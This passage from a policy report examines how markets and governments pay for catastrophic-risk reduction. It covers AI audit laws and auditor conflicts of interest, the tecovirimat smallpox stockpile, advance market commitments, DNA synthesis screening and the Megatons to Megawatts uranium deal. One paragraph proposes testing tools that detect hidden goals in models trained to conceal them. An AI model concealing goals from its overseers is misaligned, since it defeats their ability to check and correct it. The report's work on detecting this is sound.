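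These rules would exclude some of the most likely candidates. In Illinois, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic, which owns part of it. In California, Apollo could not audit a monitoring system that it had built for a developer. It is less clear whether Gray Swan could audit OpenAI, which buys its products. Kolter also has roles at both companies. The Illinois Act makes auditors disclose conflicts of interest but doesn't define "financial interest", so selling other services to a client may or may not count. Such sales have mattered a great deal in financial auditing. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001, and in 2000 it earned more from selling Enron consulting and other services than from the audit.

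None of the three laws contains any of the four changes that the researchers made in Gujarat. In Illinois the developer picks the auditor, pays it directly and can replace it the next year. Nobody repeats any of the auditor's work, and the state would struggle to do so because developers only have to send it the redacted report. The Act sets fines for developers who skip the audit but no penalty for an auditor who signs a false one. California can remove a bad auditor from its register, but under AB 1405 the state investigates after somebody complains, and nobody may complain if the auditor and its client are both satisfied.

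Illinois could add some of these protections cheaply. The Act already charges each large developer a share of the state's cost of running the law, so the state could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself. If an audit cost $3 million and a second team repeated a fifth of it, the extra cost would be about $600,000 per developer. Congress did something similar for financial auditing after Enron, when it created a board that inspects auditors' work and is funded mostly by a levy on listed companies and brokers.

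Random assignment would be harder because developers would object to opening their most valuable secrets to a firm they hadn't chosen. That concern is partly reasonable, since a careless auditor could leak a model. As a workable compromise, the state could approve a short list of auditors with good security and pick one for each developer. If the list had only four names, a developer would often get an auditor it had met before, but it could no longer dismiss one for being strict.

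Paying auditors for accuracy needs the most care. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), a modelling paper by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, warns against rewarding auditors mainly for catching unsafe behaviour. If developers learn to behave well whenever the auditor is good, a good auditor finds little and earns little, so nobody invests in becoming one. The paper recommends paying auditors unless evidence shows that they missed something they should have found. Illinois could apply this by withholding part of the fee for a year or two, then paying it if no incident or whistleblower had exposed a fault by then.

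### Whether there are enough auditors

AI companies have mostly accepted audits, at least in forms that require little of them. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the California bills, according to Byoviral Pulse's *Newsom signs AI safety bills backed by Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), which cites Politico. Their support is weak evidence that the laws will be effective, since a voluntary scheme places no burden on developers that don't take part. Both companies also already pay for outside assessments, which a smaller rival would find harder to afford.

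The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was more doubtful. According to a 2025 summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it warned in a letter about AB 1405 that the audit industry was still developing and that audits were expensive. The first point is fair. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini searched for everyone who audited algorithms or did closely related work, and found 189 organisations. Much of the work in the field concerns bias and discrimination, and few of those organisations could judge whether a frontier developer's defences against theft or loss of control were adequate.

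However, Illinois needs few auditors. Apollo has sent six people to OpenAI for four months, which is two person-years of work. If eight developers qualified and each audit took that much work, the audits would need 16 full-time people. METR alone has at least 25 technical staff. An accounting firm could also do the audits by hiring a few specialists, because much of the work is checking records and internal controls, which accountants already do.

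The harder problem is finding people who know frontier AI well and have no ties to the companies that build it. Most people with that knowledge gained it at those companies, hope to work there, or sell something to them. METR is among the most independent groups. The Illinois Act allows developers to pay auditors but doesn't require it, so METR could do an audit without breaking its rule against charging developers for such work. Its donors would then cover a cost that the law was meant to place on some of the richest companies in the world.

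The market is also too small for venture capital. Eight developers paying $3 million each would spend $24 million a year. If one company won all that business and sold itself for ten times its revenue, it would fetch $240 million, about an eighth of the exit that Ralston's fund needs to make 100 times its money. An auditor with venture investors would therefore have to sell developers other products, and each extra product would give it another reason not to upset them. A partnership or a nonprofit that charged fees could cover its expenses with audits alone.

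## A smallpox drug made for a government stockpile

A government can pay for safety work instead of requiring companies to pay for it. The United States has spent roughly $1 billion on tecovirimat, a drug for smallpox, which last infected anyone in 1978. The drug's maker, SIGA Technologies, is a small Nasdaq-listed company in New York that gets most of its revenue from sales to the American and other governments.

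Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people it infected. The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially keep the virus. Governments worry that someone has a secret stock or could rebuild the virus from synthetic DNA. The United States holds enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, so an attack could kill a great many people but would be unlikely to end humanity. The case mainly shows how a government can pay a company to prepare for a disaster that may never happen.

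### How the government became a customer

A drug company normally recovers the cost of its research by selling to patients. A smallpox drug would have patients only after an attack, when it would be too late to start developing one. In 2004, three years after someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, Congress passed the Project BioShield Act. It set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for drugs, vaccines and other products against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks. A purchase goes through four steps:

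1. The Department of Homeland Security decides that a particular agent, such as smallpox, is a material threat to the population.
2. The health department works out what product it needs and how much of it.
3. It signs a contract with a company, even if the product is still years from approval.
4. The company delivers the product to the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's reserve of medical supplies.

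In November 2004 a small company called VaxGen won the first big contract, agreeing to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877.5 million. The government would pay almost nothing until VaxGen delivered. The vaccine proved unstable, VaxGen missed a deadline for starting a trial, and the government cancelled the contract in December 2006.

That month Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an agency in the health department. BARDA can pay for late-stage trials and manufacturing before a company has anything to deliver, and can then buy the finished product, so a small company doesn't have to finance the whole project on the promise of a later purchase.

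### Approval without patients

The drug company ViroPharma and scientists from the US Army discovered tecovirimat by testing more than 350,000 compounds against a relative of smallpox. SIGA bought the project in 2004 and developed it largely with public money. The drug blocks a protein that the virus uses to wrap itself in an outer membrane. Without this membrane, the virus spreads poorly from cell to cell.

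In May 2011 BARDA signed a contract with SIGA worth about $433 million for 1.7 million courses of its smallpox drug (a standard adult course is 600 milligrams twice a day for 14 days). The contract included an option on 12 million more courses, but BARDA removed it after a competitor protested. SIGA delivered 2 million courses, 300,000 of them at no extra charge, and most reached the stockpile before the drug was approved.

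SIGA couldn't test the drug on people with smallpox, and infecting volunteers would have been unethical. Under a rule for such cases, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug on animal evidence if scientists understand reasonably well how the drug works, the benefit appears in more than one suitable species, the study measures something that matters to patients (usually survival), and the results help researchers choose a human dose. SIGA still had to show that the drug was safe in people.

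Researchers infected monkeys with monkeypox virus and rabbits with rabbitpox virus, both at doses that killed nearly all untreated animals. More than 90 per cent of the animals given the most effective doses of tecovirimat survived. No serious safety problems appeared in 359 healthy people who took the drug. The FDA approved it in July 2018, which earned SIGA a voucher for a faster review of another drug. SIGA sold the voucher to Eli Lilly for $95 million.

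Two months after the approval, BARDA signed a second contract worth up to about $600 million. It covered almost 1.5 million courses of capsules, at about $310 each, and 212,000 courses of an intravenous version for people too ill to swallow. BARDA has also kept paying for development. SIGA (2025) reports that BARDA added $27 million to the contract in the second quarter of 2025 for a children's version and manufacturing.

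### What SIGA earned

SIGA's revenue reached $477 million in 2018, mostly because accounting rules had stopped it from counting earlier deliveries until the FDA approved the drug, so the later figures give a better picture of the business. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from SIGA's annual results, and the 2026 figures come from SIGA (2026).

| Year | Revenue | Net profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $125.0 million | $56.3 million |
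| 2021 | $133.7 million | $69.5 million |
| 2022 | $110.8 million | $33.9 million |
| 2023 | $139.9 million | $68.1 million |
| 2024 | $138.7 million | $59.2 million |
| 2025 | $94.6 million | $23.3 million |
| January to September 2026 | $48.6 million | $6.1 million |

SIGA has a good business even though almost nobody takes its drug. Taxes pay for the stockpile, so free riding doesn't prevent the sale. Both sides can count the courses delivered, and SIGA gets paid whether or not an attack happens. The capsules expire, so the government has to keep replacing them to stay prepared.

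Shareholders can value a contract that states the number of courses and the price. But the market is small by venture capital standards. *SIGA Technologies* (Prakash, 2025) reports that the stock market valued SIGA at $402 million in March 2025. That is about a fifth of the $2 billion exit that Ralston's fund would need to make 100 times its money.

SIGA's counterfactual impact is hard to separate from the government's. Army scientists helped find tecovirimat, and taxpayers paid for much of its development and nearly all of the early purchases. Another company could probably have developed the drug under the same government contracts, but hardly any would have tried without them.

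### Waiting for the next order

SIGA's income depends on the timing of a few orders. It made $41.0 million of its 2026 revenue in the second quarter and lost money in the first and the third. By September it had filled the last order under the 2018 contract, and in November it was still negotiating a new contract. Foreign sales help only a little. In October Canada agreed to buy up to about $15 million of capsules by March 2031, but it firmly committed to only about $9 million of that.

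The buyer can also change its mind for political reasons. In August 2025, US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. began winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million, although the technology had produced two of the main Covid-19 vaccines. A company that had hired staff and built equipment for one of those projects would have had few other customers.

SIGA also had bargaining power, as the only seller of an approved drug. The first contract cost the government a little over $200 a course, counting the free ones. The second contract's price was more than 40 per cent higher, while general prices had risen by about 12 per cent. Some of the difference may reflect the generous terms of the first contract, so it doesn't prove that SIGA overcharged. The FDA approved a second smallpox drug, brincidofovir, in 2021, and BARDA's first order for it cost about $360 a course.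 A second supplier didn't make treatment cheaper, but having both drugs would help if the virus became resistant to one, because they attack it in different ways.

### Whether the drug works

The best human evidence comes from mpox, a milder disease caused by a related virus. In a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 597 patients received either tecovirimat or a placebo. The trial was designed to measure how long patients' lesions took to heal, and SIGA (2024) reported that the drug did not significantly shorten that time. Across both groups, 1.7 per cent of participants died. SIGA pointed to improvement among patients who had severe disease or had started treatment within seven days of their first symptoms. These results come from a preliminary analysis of smaller groups, so they are more a reason to run another trial than evidence that the drug works.

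A second large trial, on a different strain of the mpox virus, stopped enrolling patients in late 2024 because the drug did not speed healing or reduce pain. Quartr's *SIGA Technologies (SIGA) Q4 2025 earnings summary* notes that SIGA expected the European regulator to withdraw approval for mpox in March 2026 but keep it for smallpox.

The monkeys that tecovirimat saved had the virus that causes mpox, so these trials weaken the case that the drug's results in animals predict its results in people. They don't show that it would fail against smallpox, because most of the patients would have recovered anyway, and a drug can prevent deaths from a severe infection without making a mild rash heal sooner.

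The government can have good reason to buy a drug that may not work. Suppose an attack infected a million Americans who then took tecovirimat, and the drug cut the death rate from 30 per cent to 20 per cent. It would save 100,000 lives, worth $1 trillion at $10 million each. A $600 million purchase would be worthwhile if the chance of such an attack before the capsules expired was more than about one in 1,700. If the drug saved only one patient in a hundred, the chance would have to be more than about one in 170. The purchase could still be sensible, but the case for it would depend much more on how likely an attack is.

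SIGA was paid for delivering courses, so these results did not reduce its earnings from past deliveries. BARDA could have tied part of the price to later human trials, but a company that had to wait for an outbreak of a related disease might have asked for more money up front.

### Threats the buyer hasn't named

BioShield pays only for countermeasures to threats that the government has identified, so a company that depends on it has little reason to prepare for others. SIGA has worked on a children's version of tecovirimat, on the drug's use before symptoms appear, and on antibodies against the family of viruses that includes smallpox. It also paid a special dividend of 60 cents a share in both 2025 and 2026. The two payments came to roughly $86 million on about 71.5 million shares, slightly more than the company's combined profit for 2024 and 2025.

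SIGA's shareholders were entitled to that money, and nobody had offered to pay the company to study another virus. But an attacker can choose a pathogen that isn't on the list. This is a serious gap for existential risk, because an engineered virus that could threaten humanity might be one no government has seen.

### An advance market commitment

BARDA chooses a company and helps pay for a particular product. In an advance market commitment, the buyer instead promises to pay a set price for any product that meets a published standard, and companies decide whether to develop one.

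Once a company has paid for research and a factory, a powerful buyer can insist on a price that barely covers the cost of making each dose. A company that foresees this won't build the factory. A binding contract signed before the company invests prevents the buyer from forcing the price down later.

The best-known example is a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year, mostly in poor countries. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for low-income countries, ran the purchasing.

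Companies offered to supply a fixed number of doses a year for ten years, toward a target of 200 million a year. A company that offered 15 per cent of the target received a claim on 15 per cent of the $1.5 billion. Gavi and the countries would pay at most $3.50 a dose, which the designers chose to cover the expected long-run production cost. The donors' fund added another $3.50 to each of the early doses to help companies recover the cost of extra factory capacity.

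GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer each initially offered 30 million doses a year, 15 per cent of the target, so each was allotted 15 per cent of the $1.5 billion subsidy. That $225 million was enough to raise the price to $7 for about 64 million doses. At the maximum price, each company would earn $1.275 billion from 300 million doses over ten years, an average of $4.25 a dose. Most of that would come from ordinary purchases, so the subsidy worked only because Gavi was ready to spend much more.

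Countries had to request the vaccine and pay a small part of its price, so a company couldn't collect money for a product that met the standard but nobody wanted. BARDA had no similar check when it bought tecovirimat.

In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder report that three pneumococcal vaccines had been developed and that more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. To judge how much the commitment had contributed, they compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea and had no such commitment. In the countries that Gavi supports, coverage caught up with the world average nearly five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine.

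That comparison is suggestive, but the two vaccines differed in other ways. For example, the World Health Organization recommended the pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries two years before it recommended the rotavirus vaccine. Kremer had also argued for advance market commitments for years, so he wasn't a neutral judge.

Critics such as the charity Médecins Sans Frontières object that donors paid too much for vaccines that GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer were already developing for rich countries, where they expected large profits. Kremer and his colleagues largely accept that the research would have happened anyway, and argue that the commitment's main effect was on factory capacity. Even that effect is uncertain, because Gavi could have signed ordinary long-term contracts with the same companies. The pneumococcal vaccine therefore can't show that a commitment can lead to a product nobody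 was close to making, which would be the strongest case for using one.

### When screening DNA loses the order

Companies that make synthetic DNA can reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic by refusing dangerous orders. A researcher submits a genetic sequence online, and the company mails back the DNA. To screen an order, the company compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it.

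Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, promise to follow a common screening protocol. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), which argues for compulsory screening, cites an expert estimate that 20 per cent of orders still go unscreened. Yet *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Both can be true, because a few large companies fill most orders and some suppliers may screen without advertising it.

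In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a DNA company that screens its orders, explains that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. A rival that skips screening may win the order. The public gets nearly all of the benefit of screening, and if somebody did misuse the DNA, investigators might never trace it to the company that made it.

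Charities have removed part of the cost of checking DNA sequences. The Center for Health Security lists SecureDNA, a free nonprofit service that can recognise sequences as short as 30 base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. The charity IBBIS offers an open-source alternative called the Common Mechanism. According to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), no supplier can now credibly claim that checking sequences is too expensive. Staff at Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds screening tools, wrote the paper.

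Checking customers costs more. IFP cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer and AI-assisted review cost $1.18. A typical order for a gene-length piece of DNA costs $70 to $210. If a company made a 10 per cent profit on a new customer's $100 order, human review would cost more than that profit, while AI-assisted review would take about an eighth of it.

A company that screens might advertise this to attract customers, but IFP points out that a public list of suppliers that screen would also show an attacker which ones to avoid. In IFP's model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10 to 20 per cent achieves almost nothing, and the benefit grows quickly only above 50 or 60 per cent. Voluntary screening can therefore impose costs on the first companies to adopt it while protecting hardly anyone.

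### Screening laws in late 2026

The American government has started to change those incentives through its purchasing. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main terms. Suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, using a tool that the standards body NIST has tested. NIST will also run surprise tests on suppliers. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

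Screening now helps suppliers keep customers. This can work abroad too. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had begun using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the American market may spread screening this way without a treaty.

But the policy doesn't cover laboratories that receive only private funding, and a later president could revise it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further criticisms that experts made to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT objects that the policy leaves out shorter pieces of DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it doesn't apply to DNA-printing machines already in laboratories. NIST may also lack the money to do its part. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to private customers,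 and major American suppliers support legislation covering the whole market.

Britain has only voluntary guidance, published in October 2024. In August 2026 ministers were considering a law, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. IFP cites a British study which found that compulsory screening would bring £3.50 of benefits for every £1 spent, or a net £150 million a year, which implies a total cost of about £60 million a year. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require screening, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before it becomes law.

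### What a government has to specify

To buy a reduction in risk, a government has to specify the threat it wants to reduce, what counts as an acceptable product, how much it needs and how to check that the product works. Tecovirimat fitted these requirements fairly well, though survival in monkeys and rabbits was an imperfect test of whether it would work in people. When the United States bought uranium from Russian warheads, both sides could weigh and analyse the material.

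A government can require DNA suppliers to catch a specified share of disguised dangerous orders, but it has to keep changing the test. Monrad and colleagues (2026) warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new ways of joining short pieces of DNA and more capable AI have made many current screening methods inadequate. Since each supplier can screen its own orders, a government can require screening and let customers pay for it instead of funding it with taxes.

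A government can't order a drug for a virus that doesn't exist yet, but it could buy things that work against many pathogens, such as reusable masks that filter a stated share of particles, or a detection network like the one the OpenAI Foundation is helping to fund. It could also pay a vaccine maker to keep a factory ready, and test the company each year with an unfamiliar virus. The company would receive full payment only if it had a vaccine candidate ready for trials by a deadline.

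An advance commitment for AI safety would need a similar test. A government might offer $200 million for a tool that could find the hidden goal in nine out of ten models trained by an independent team to conceal one. Several companies could compete for the money, and the government would pay nothing if they all failed. But these models would only be substitutes for a dangerous AI, as the monkeys were for people with smallpox, so the government could hold back half the payment and test the tool again each year on newer models that the seller had not seen.

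## The commercial sale of uranium from Russian warheads

Uranium from Russian nuclear warheads had immediate customers because power companies could use it in their reactors. Under an agreement signed in February 1993, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium into reactor fuel, and the American company USEC supplied it to power companies. The last shipment in the programme, known as Megatons to Megawatts, reached Baltimore on 10 December 2013, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Last HEU-LEU program shipment to leave Russia* (2013).

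The Soviet Union had made more than 1,000 tonnes of this uranium before it collapsed in 1991. Aizenman's *National security for sale* points out that arms-control treaties were already leading Russia to dismantle most of its warheads. The new danger was that a nearly bankrupt state would lose track of the material removed from them. In October 1991 Thomas Neff of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that the United States buy the uranium as fuel.

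A bomb made from stolen uranium might have destroyed a city but not humanity, so most of the programme's benefit falls outside existential risk. The programme also made Russia's disarmament harder to reverse, although Russia kept roughly as much weapons-grade uranium as it gave up.

### Turning a bomb into fuel

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Reactor fuel needs 4 to 5 per cent and a bomb about 90 per cent. Raising the percentage, which is called enrichment, takes large plants and a lot of work. Lowering it only takes mixing. Timbie (2004), in *Energy from Bombs*, gives the quantities that Russia mixed each year. For one tonne of weapons-grade uranium, they work out as follows:

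| | Uranium | Share that is uranium-235 | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-grade uranium | 1 tonne | 90 per cent | 0.90 tonnes |
| Weaker uranium added to it | 29.5 tonnes | 1.5 per cent | 0.44 tonnes |
| Reactor fuel | 30.5 tonnes | 4.4 per cent | 1.34 tonnes |

Russia took waste from its enrichment plants, enriched it to 1.5 per cent, and used it to dilute the warhead uranium. The waste had very little uranium-234 or uranium-236, and diluting with natural uranium would have left too much of these two forms in the fuel.

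The industry measures enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The fuel made each year from 30 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium contained about 5.5 million SWU, but making the weaker uranium used to dilute the weapons material took about 4 million. Russia therefore had to do new enrichment work equal to nearly three-quarters of what it sold. Timbie, a State Department official, concludes that dilution is an inefficient way to make fuel and makes sense only as a way to get rid of bomb material.

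### How much it removed, and what it earned

America's National Nuclear Security Administration counts the 500 tonnes as the equivalent of 20,000 warheads, or 25 kilograms each. Its announcement, reprinted in the Los Alamos Daily Post as *20-Year Partnership Converts 20,000 Russian Nuclear Warheads into Fuel for U.S. Electricity*, says the fuel generated nearly 10 per cent of American electricity for 15 years, about half of the country's nuclear power. *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013), from the US Energy Information Administration, gives a lower share. It estimates that the programme met about a third of American reactors' enrichment needs over its whole life. Deliveries took about five years to reach full volume, which probably explains some of the difference.

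When the two countries signed the deal, Russia expected to earn about $12 billion, with $8 billion for enrichment and $4 billion for the natural uranium in the fuel. When the programme ended, USEC and the White House described it as an $8 billion programme, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013). That is close to the original estimate for enrichment alone, and comes to about $400,000 per warhead. The Russian news agency RIA Novosti put Russia's total earnings at $17 billion, according to *Warheads-for-fuel U.S.-Russian program completed* (2013). Higher uranium prices in the programme's second decade could explain much of the gap, but the same article gives the first shipments' date as 1998, three years too late, so its earnings figure should be treated with some caution.

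Most of the money came from power companies, which needed fuel anyway and got the same electricity from warhead uranium as from mined uranium. They had no reason to free ride, because a company that didn't pay got no fuel.

### Why USEC could gain if the deal failed

USEC began in July 1993 as a federal corporation that took over the Energy Department's enrichment business. It ran the only two enrichment plants in the country, in Ohio and Kentucky, and the government made it the sole American buyer under the Russian agreement. In July 1998 the government sold USEC to private investors and collected about $1.9 billion.

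Every unit of enrichment that USEC bought from Russia replaced one it could have made itself. In *The HEU Deal and the U.S. Enrichment Corporation*, Falkenrath (1996) put USEC's production cost at $60 per separative work unit (SWU), while the agreed Russian price was about $82. At full deliveries, the difference would cost USEC about $121 million a year. USEC's payments also went to the Russian atomic energy ministry, which competed with it for customers abroad. USEC already had more capacity than it could use, but closing a plant would have angered politicians from Ohio or Kentucky.

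The $60 figure makes the Russian fuel look worse than it was. It is roughly the cost of producing one more unit in plants already running, and it leaves out most fixed costs. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Commerce's *Privatization of the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* (2000), a union of plant workers said that USEC's average cost rose from $78.50 in 1995 to $97 in 2000. The Russian fuel caused much of that rise because it left the plants half idle while many of their costs stayed the same.

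USEC acted on these incentives even before the government sold it. In July 1996, Russia offered to supply fuel made from 18 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium in 1997. USEC agreed to 12 tonnes and asked the government to approve that amount without mentioning the larger offer, according to Neff in the Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security*. After the government found out and pressed for more, USEC took 13.4 tonnes. Neff estimated in 1998 that USEC's profits would roughly triple if the agreement collapsed.

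### Paying Russia for two-thirds of its fuel

The longest dispute was over the natural uranium in the fuel, which made up about a third of the fuel's value. A power company normally buys natural uranium from a mine and pays USEC separately to enrich it. When USEC delivered Russian fuel instead, it was left with the customer's natural uranium, and Russia was supposed to be paid for an equal amount.

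American mining companies and enrichment workers complained in 1991 that Soviet uranium was selling below a fair price. To settle the case, the Commerce Department allowed unlimited imports of enrichment from warheads but barred new sales of Russian natural uranium while the market price stayed below $13 a pound. USEC had no use for the leftover uranium and couldn't resell it. Its contract let it delay paying for unused uranium until as late as 2013.

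In 1996 Congress gave Russia ownership of the leftover uranium and a quota, rising each year, for selling it in America. Russia still needed buyers who would hold the uranium until the quota allowed them to sell it. Three Western companies provisionally agreed to do this in June 1998.

Preparations for the sale of USEC revealed that the Energy Department had given it about 73 million pounds of natural uranium, and that USEC planned to sell more than 60 million pounds of this by 2005. That was more than American reactors used in a year. Forecasts of the uranium price fell by up to 40 per cent, and the three companies backed out of the agreement. Neff had warned officials about the transfers in May, but the Treasury went ahead with the sale of USEC. On 2 September President Yeltsin told President Clinton that he was about to announce the end of the agreement, and Clinton persuaded him not to.

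To repair the damage, Congress then provided $325 million to buy the uranium left over from 1997 and 1998, and the Energy Department promised to keep that uranium and 30 million pounds of its own off the market for ten years. A new agreement in March 1999 gave the Western companies an option to buy later uranium and let Russia take home whatever they didn't want. Russia resumed deliveries, which it had stopped for much of 1997 and again in late 1998. The $325 million was about a sixth of what the government had just earned by selling USEC.

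### A threat to resign

In 1999 the market price of enrichment fell below the fixed price that USEC paid Russia. USEC said it might resign as the government's agent unless it received $200 million over two years. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (GAO, 2000) found that USEC wasn't losing money on the Russian fuel, because it was still selling much of it under old contracts at higher prices. USEC wanted compensation for profits it had expected but not made.

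The Energy Department refused, and officials began interviewing companies that might replace USEC. In December USEC dropped its demand, saying that giving up the role would cost it more in the long run. Its profits might have tripled if the Russian fuel had disappeared, but if it had resigned, a competitor would have received the fuel. The threat of replacement therefore worked, even though GAO found that the committee overseeing USEC had no plan for choosing a successor.

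Some threats to the agreement had nothing to do with USEC. In May 2000, Russia stopped shipments because a Swiss trading company that had won a judgment against it seemed about to seize the payments. Clinton declared a national emergency and protected the money and uranium from seizure, and shipments soon resumed.

In 2000 USEC also tried to pay less by proposing a price based on a three-year average of market prices, minus a discount. Neff, in *Decision Time for the HEU Deal*, calculated in 2001 that USEC would then pay Russia about $73 per SWU and resell at $105. He feared that the programme would lose political support in Moscow if the terms were bad enough. The US government held back its approval until June 2002, when USEC agreed to develop a modern enrichment plant. The final contract kept a discount but provided for adjustments so that Russia would receive at least $7.5 billion for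 enrichment by 2013. The reported total of $8 billion suggests that Russia received this minimum, although inflation had made those dollars worth less than Russia expected in 1994.

### Two judgements on the programme

Joseph Stiglitz, who had been Clinton's chief economic adviser, was among the critics who predicted that USEC's private interests would conflict with the public's, according to Harper's Magazine's *Obama Nominee's Past Includes Botched Privatization of Uranium Company* (2009). Neff called the result the privatisation of national security. Falkenrath blamed the officials who had given a disarmament programme to a company that would earn more without it. He didn't blame USEC, because its managers owed a duty to its present and future shareholders. He wanted the government to keep USEC so that it could order the company to accept lower profits.

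The government already owned USEC in 1996, when USEC concealed the Russian offer, so state ownership would have helped only if officials had also watched the negotiations. But private ownership made the problem worse, because in 1999 the government had to find a rival to threaten USEC with, while two years earlier it could have told USEC what to do.

The case for commercial sale is that Russia delivered all 500 tonnes on schedule, through three American presidencies and several crises between the two countries. GAO found that USEC had always paid Russia and accepted shipments on time. Power Magazine reported that Ernest Moniz, the energy secretary in 2013, called the program one of the most successful nonproliferation partnerships ever. The American government spent about half a billion dollars on leftover uranium in the early years, and by 2001 had spent or budgeted another $89 million for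 monitoring. If taxpayers had bought all the fuel, Congress would have had to approve far more money and could have reconsidered every year.

The revenue also paid for things the original proposal had not listed. After the Soviet collapse, Ukraine wanted compensation for the uranium in the warheads on its territory. The United States advanced Russia $160 million to send Ukraine reactor fuel, Ukraine gave up 1,900 strategic warheads, and Russia repaid the advance out of its later deliveries. Despite his criticism, Neff valued the programme partly because the money went to the closed cities where Russia's weapons scientists lived and gave them a reason to cooperate with American inspectors.

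Selling the fuel made the programme affordable, but most of the avoidable trouble came from selling it through a company with its own enrichment plants. In the 1990s the US government had little choice but to use USEC, because only USEC had enough customers under contract to absorb so much Russian fuel. But the government did not have to sell USEC to investors, and it could have waited until it had an agreement with Russia that no longer depended on the company's goodwill.

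### What became of USEC

Investors paid $14.25 a share for USEC in 1998, but by April 2000 the price had fallen to $4.50. The company had told them that a new laser method would make it the cheapest producer in the world, then abandoned the method within a year. It stopped enriching uranium in Ohio in 2001. In its first two years as a private company, it cut or planned to cut about 1,450 jobs, a third of its workforce. Much of the harm fell on a few towns, although everyone benefited from the disarmament.

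The government kept supporting USEC because it wanted an American supplier of enriched uranium. The Energy Department used uranium from its own stocks to pay for some of USEC's work. GAO found in 2011 that these payments had not complied with federal spending law. The department transferred more uranium to the company in 2012 and 2013, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2014). The Kentucky plant stopped enriching uranium in 2013. USEC filed for bankruptcy in March 2014, three months after the last Russian shipment, and emerged that September as Centrus Energy, which still supplies nuclear fuel.

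The Russian agreement contributed to this failure, but USEC would have struggled anyway because its 1950s technology used far more electricity than its European and Russian competitors' centrifuges. In a later essay published by UxC, a nuclear fuel consultancy, Neff thought that no profit-seeking company could have met all the government's demands without a subsidy. USEC was supposed to keep two old plants open, develop a new one, buy from Russia and reward its shareholders.

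### What made disarmament saleable

The programme depended first on disarmament having a by-product with a market price. Power companies already bought reactor fuel, so nobody had to persuade them to value disarmament.

A trade barrier also helped. Until 2011, Russia could sell hardly any newly enriched uranium in the United States, the world's largest market for reactor fuel, so it mainly sold uranium from dismantled warheads there. Once Russia could sell new fuel there, it had much less commercial reason to dilute old bombs. In 2004, Timbie hoped for a second agreement covering another 500 tonnes, but the two governments never made one.

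The 1993 treaty set a fixed quantity and a date for both sides, with more authority than any contract between companies could have had. Inspections made the treaty believable, because without them Russia could have sold ordinary new fuel as if it came from warheads. American staff visited the four Russian plants that processed the uranium, and instruments on the pipes at two of them continuously measured its enrichment as it flowed in and out of the mixing point. Russian inspectors visited the American plants in return. However, GAO noted that Americans weren't allowed to watch Russia take the warheads apart. They could confirm that bomb-grade uranium had become fuel, but not that it had come from a weapon.

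Finally, the American government could buy what private buyers wouldn't, block a price it disliked, and threaten to replace its agent. It used each of these powers at least once in the first ten years, and without them the programme would probably have ended in 1998.

A similar plan for plutonium, which could not be sold at a profit, was not completed. In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium, mostly as reactor fuel. Plutonium is so dangerous to handle that making fuel from it costs more than buying ordinary fuel, so both governments had to subsidise the work. Russia suspended the agreement in 2016, and the United States abandoned its unfinished fuel plant in 2018 after spending billions of dollars on it.

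Other parts of arms control yield no by-product that a company could sell. Examples are keeping fewer missiles ready to launch at a few minutes' notice, setting up a crisis hotline, and holding unofficial talks between former officials. The first two may lower the risk of a large nuclear war more directly than the uranium sales did. Governments can fund this work and donors can fund some of it, but a company would have to find something else to sell.

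## Anadyr Horizon and the barriers to selling conflict prevention

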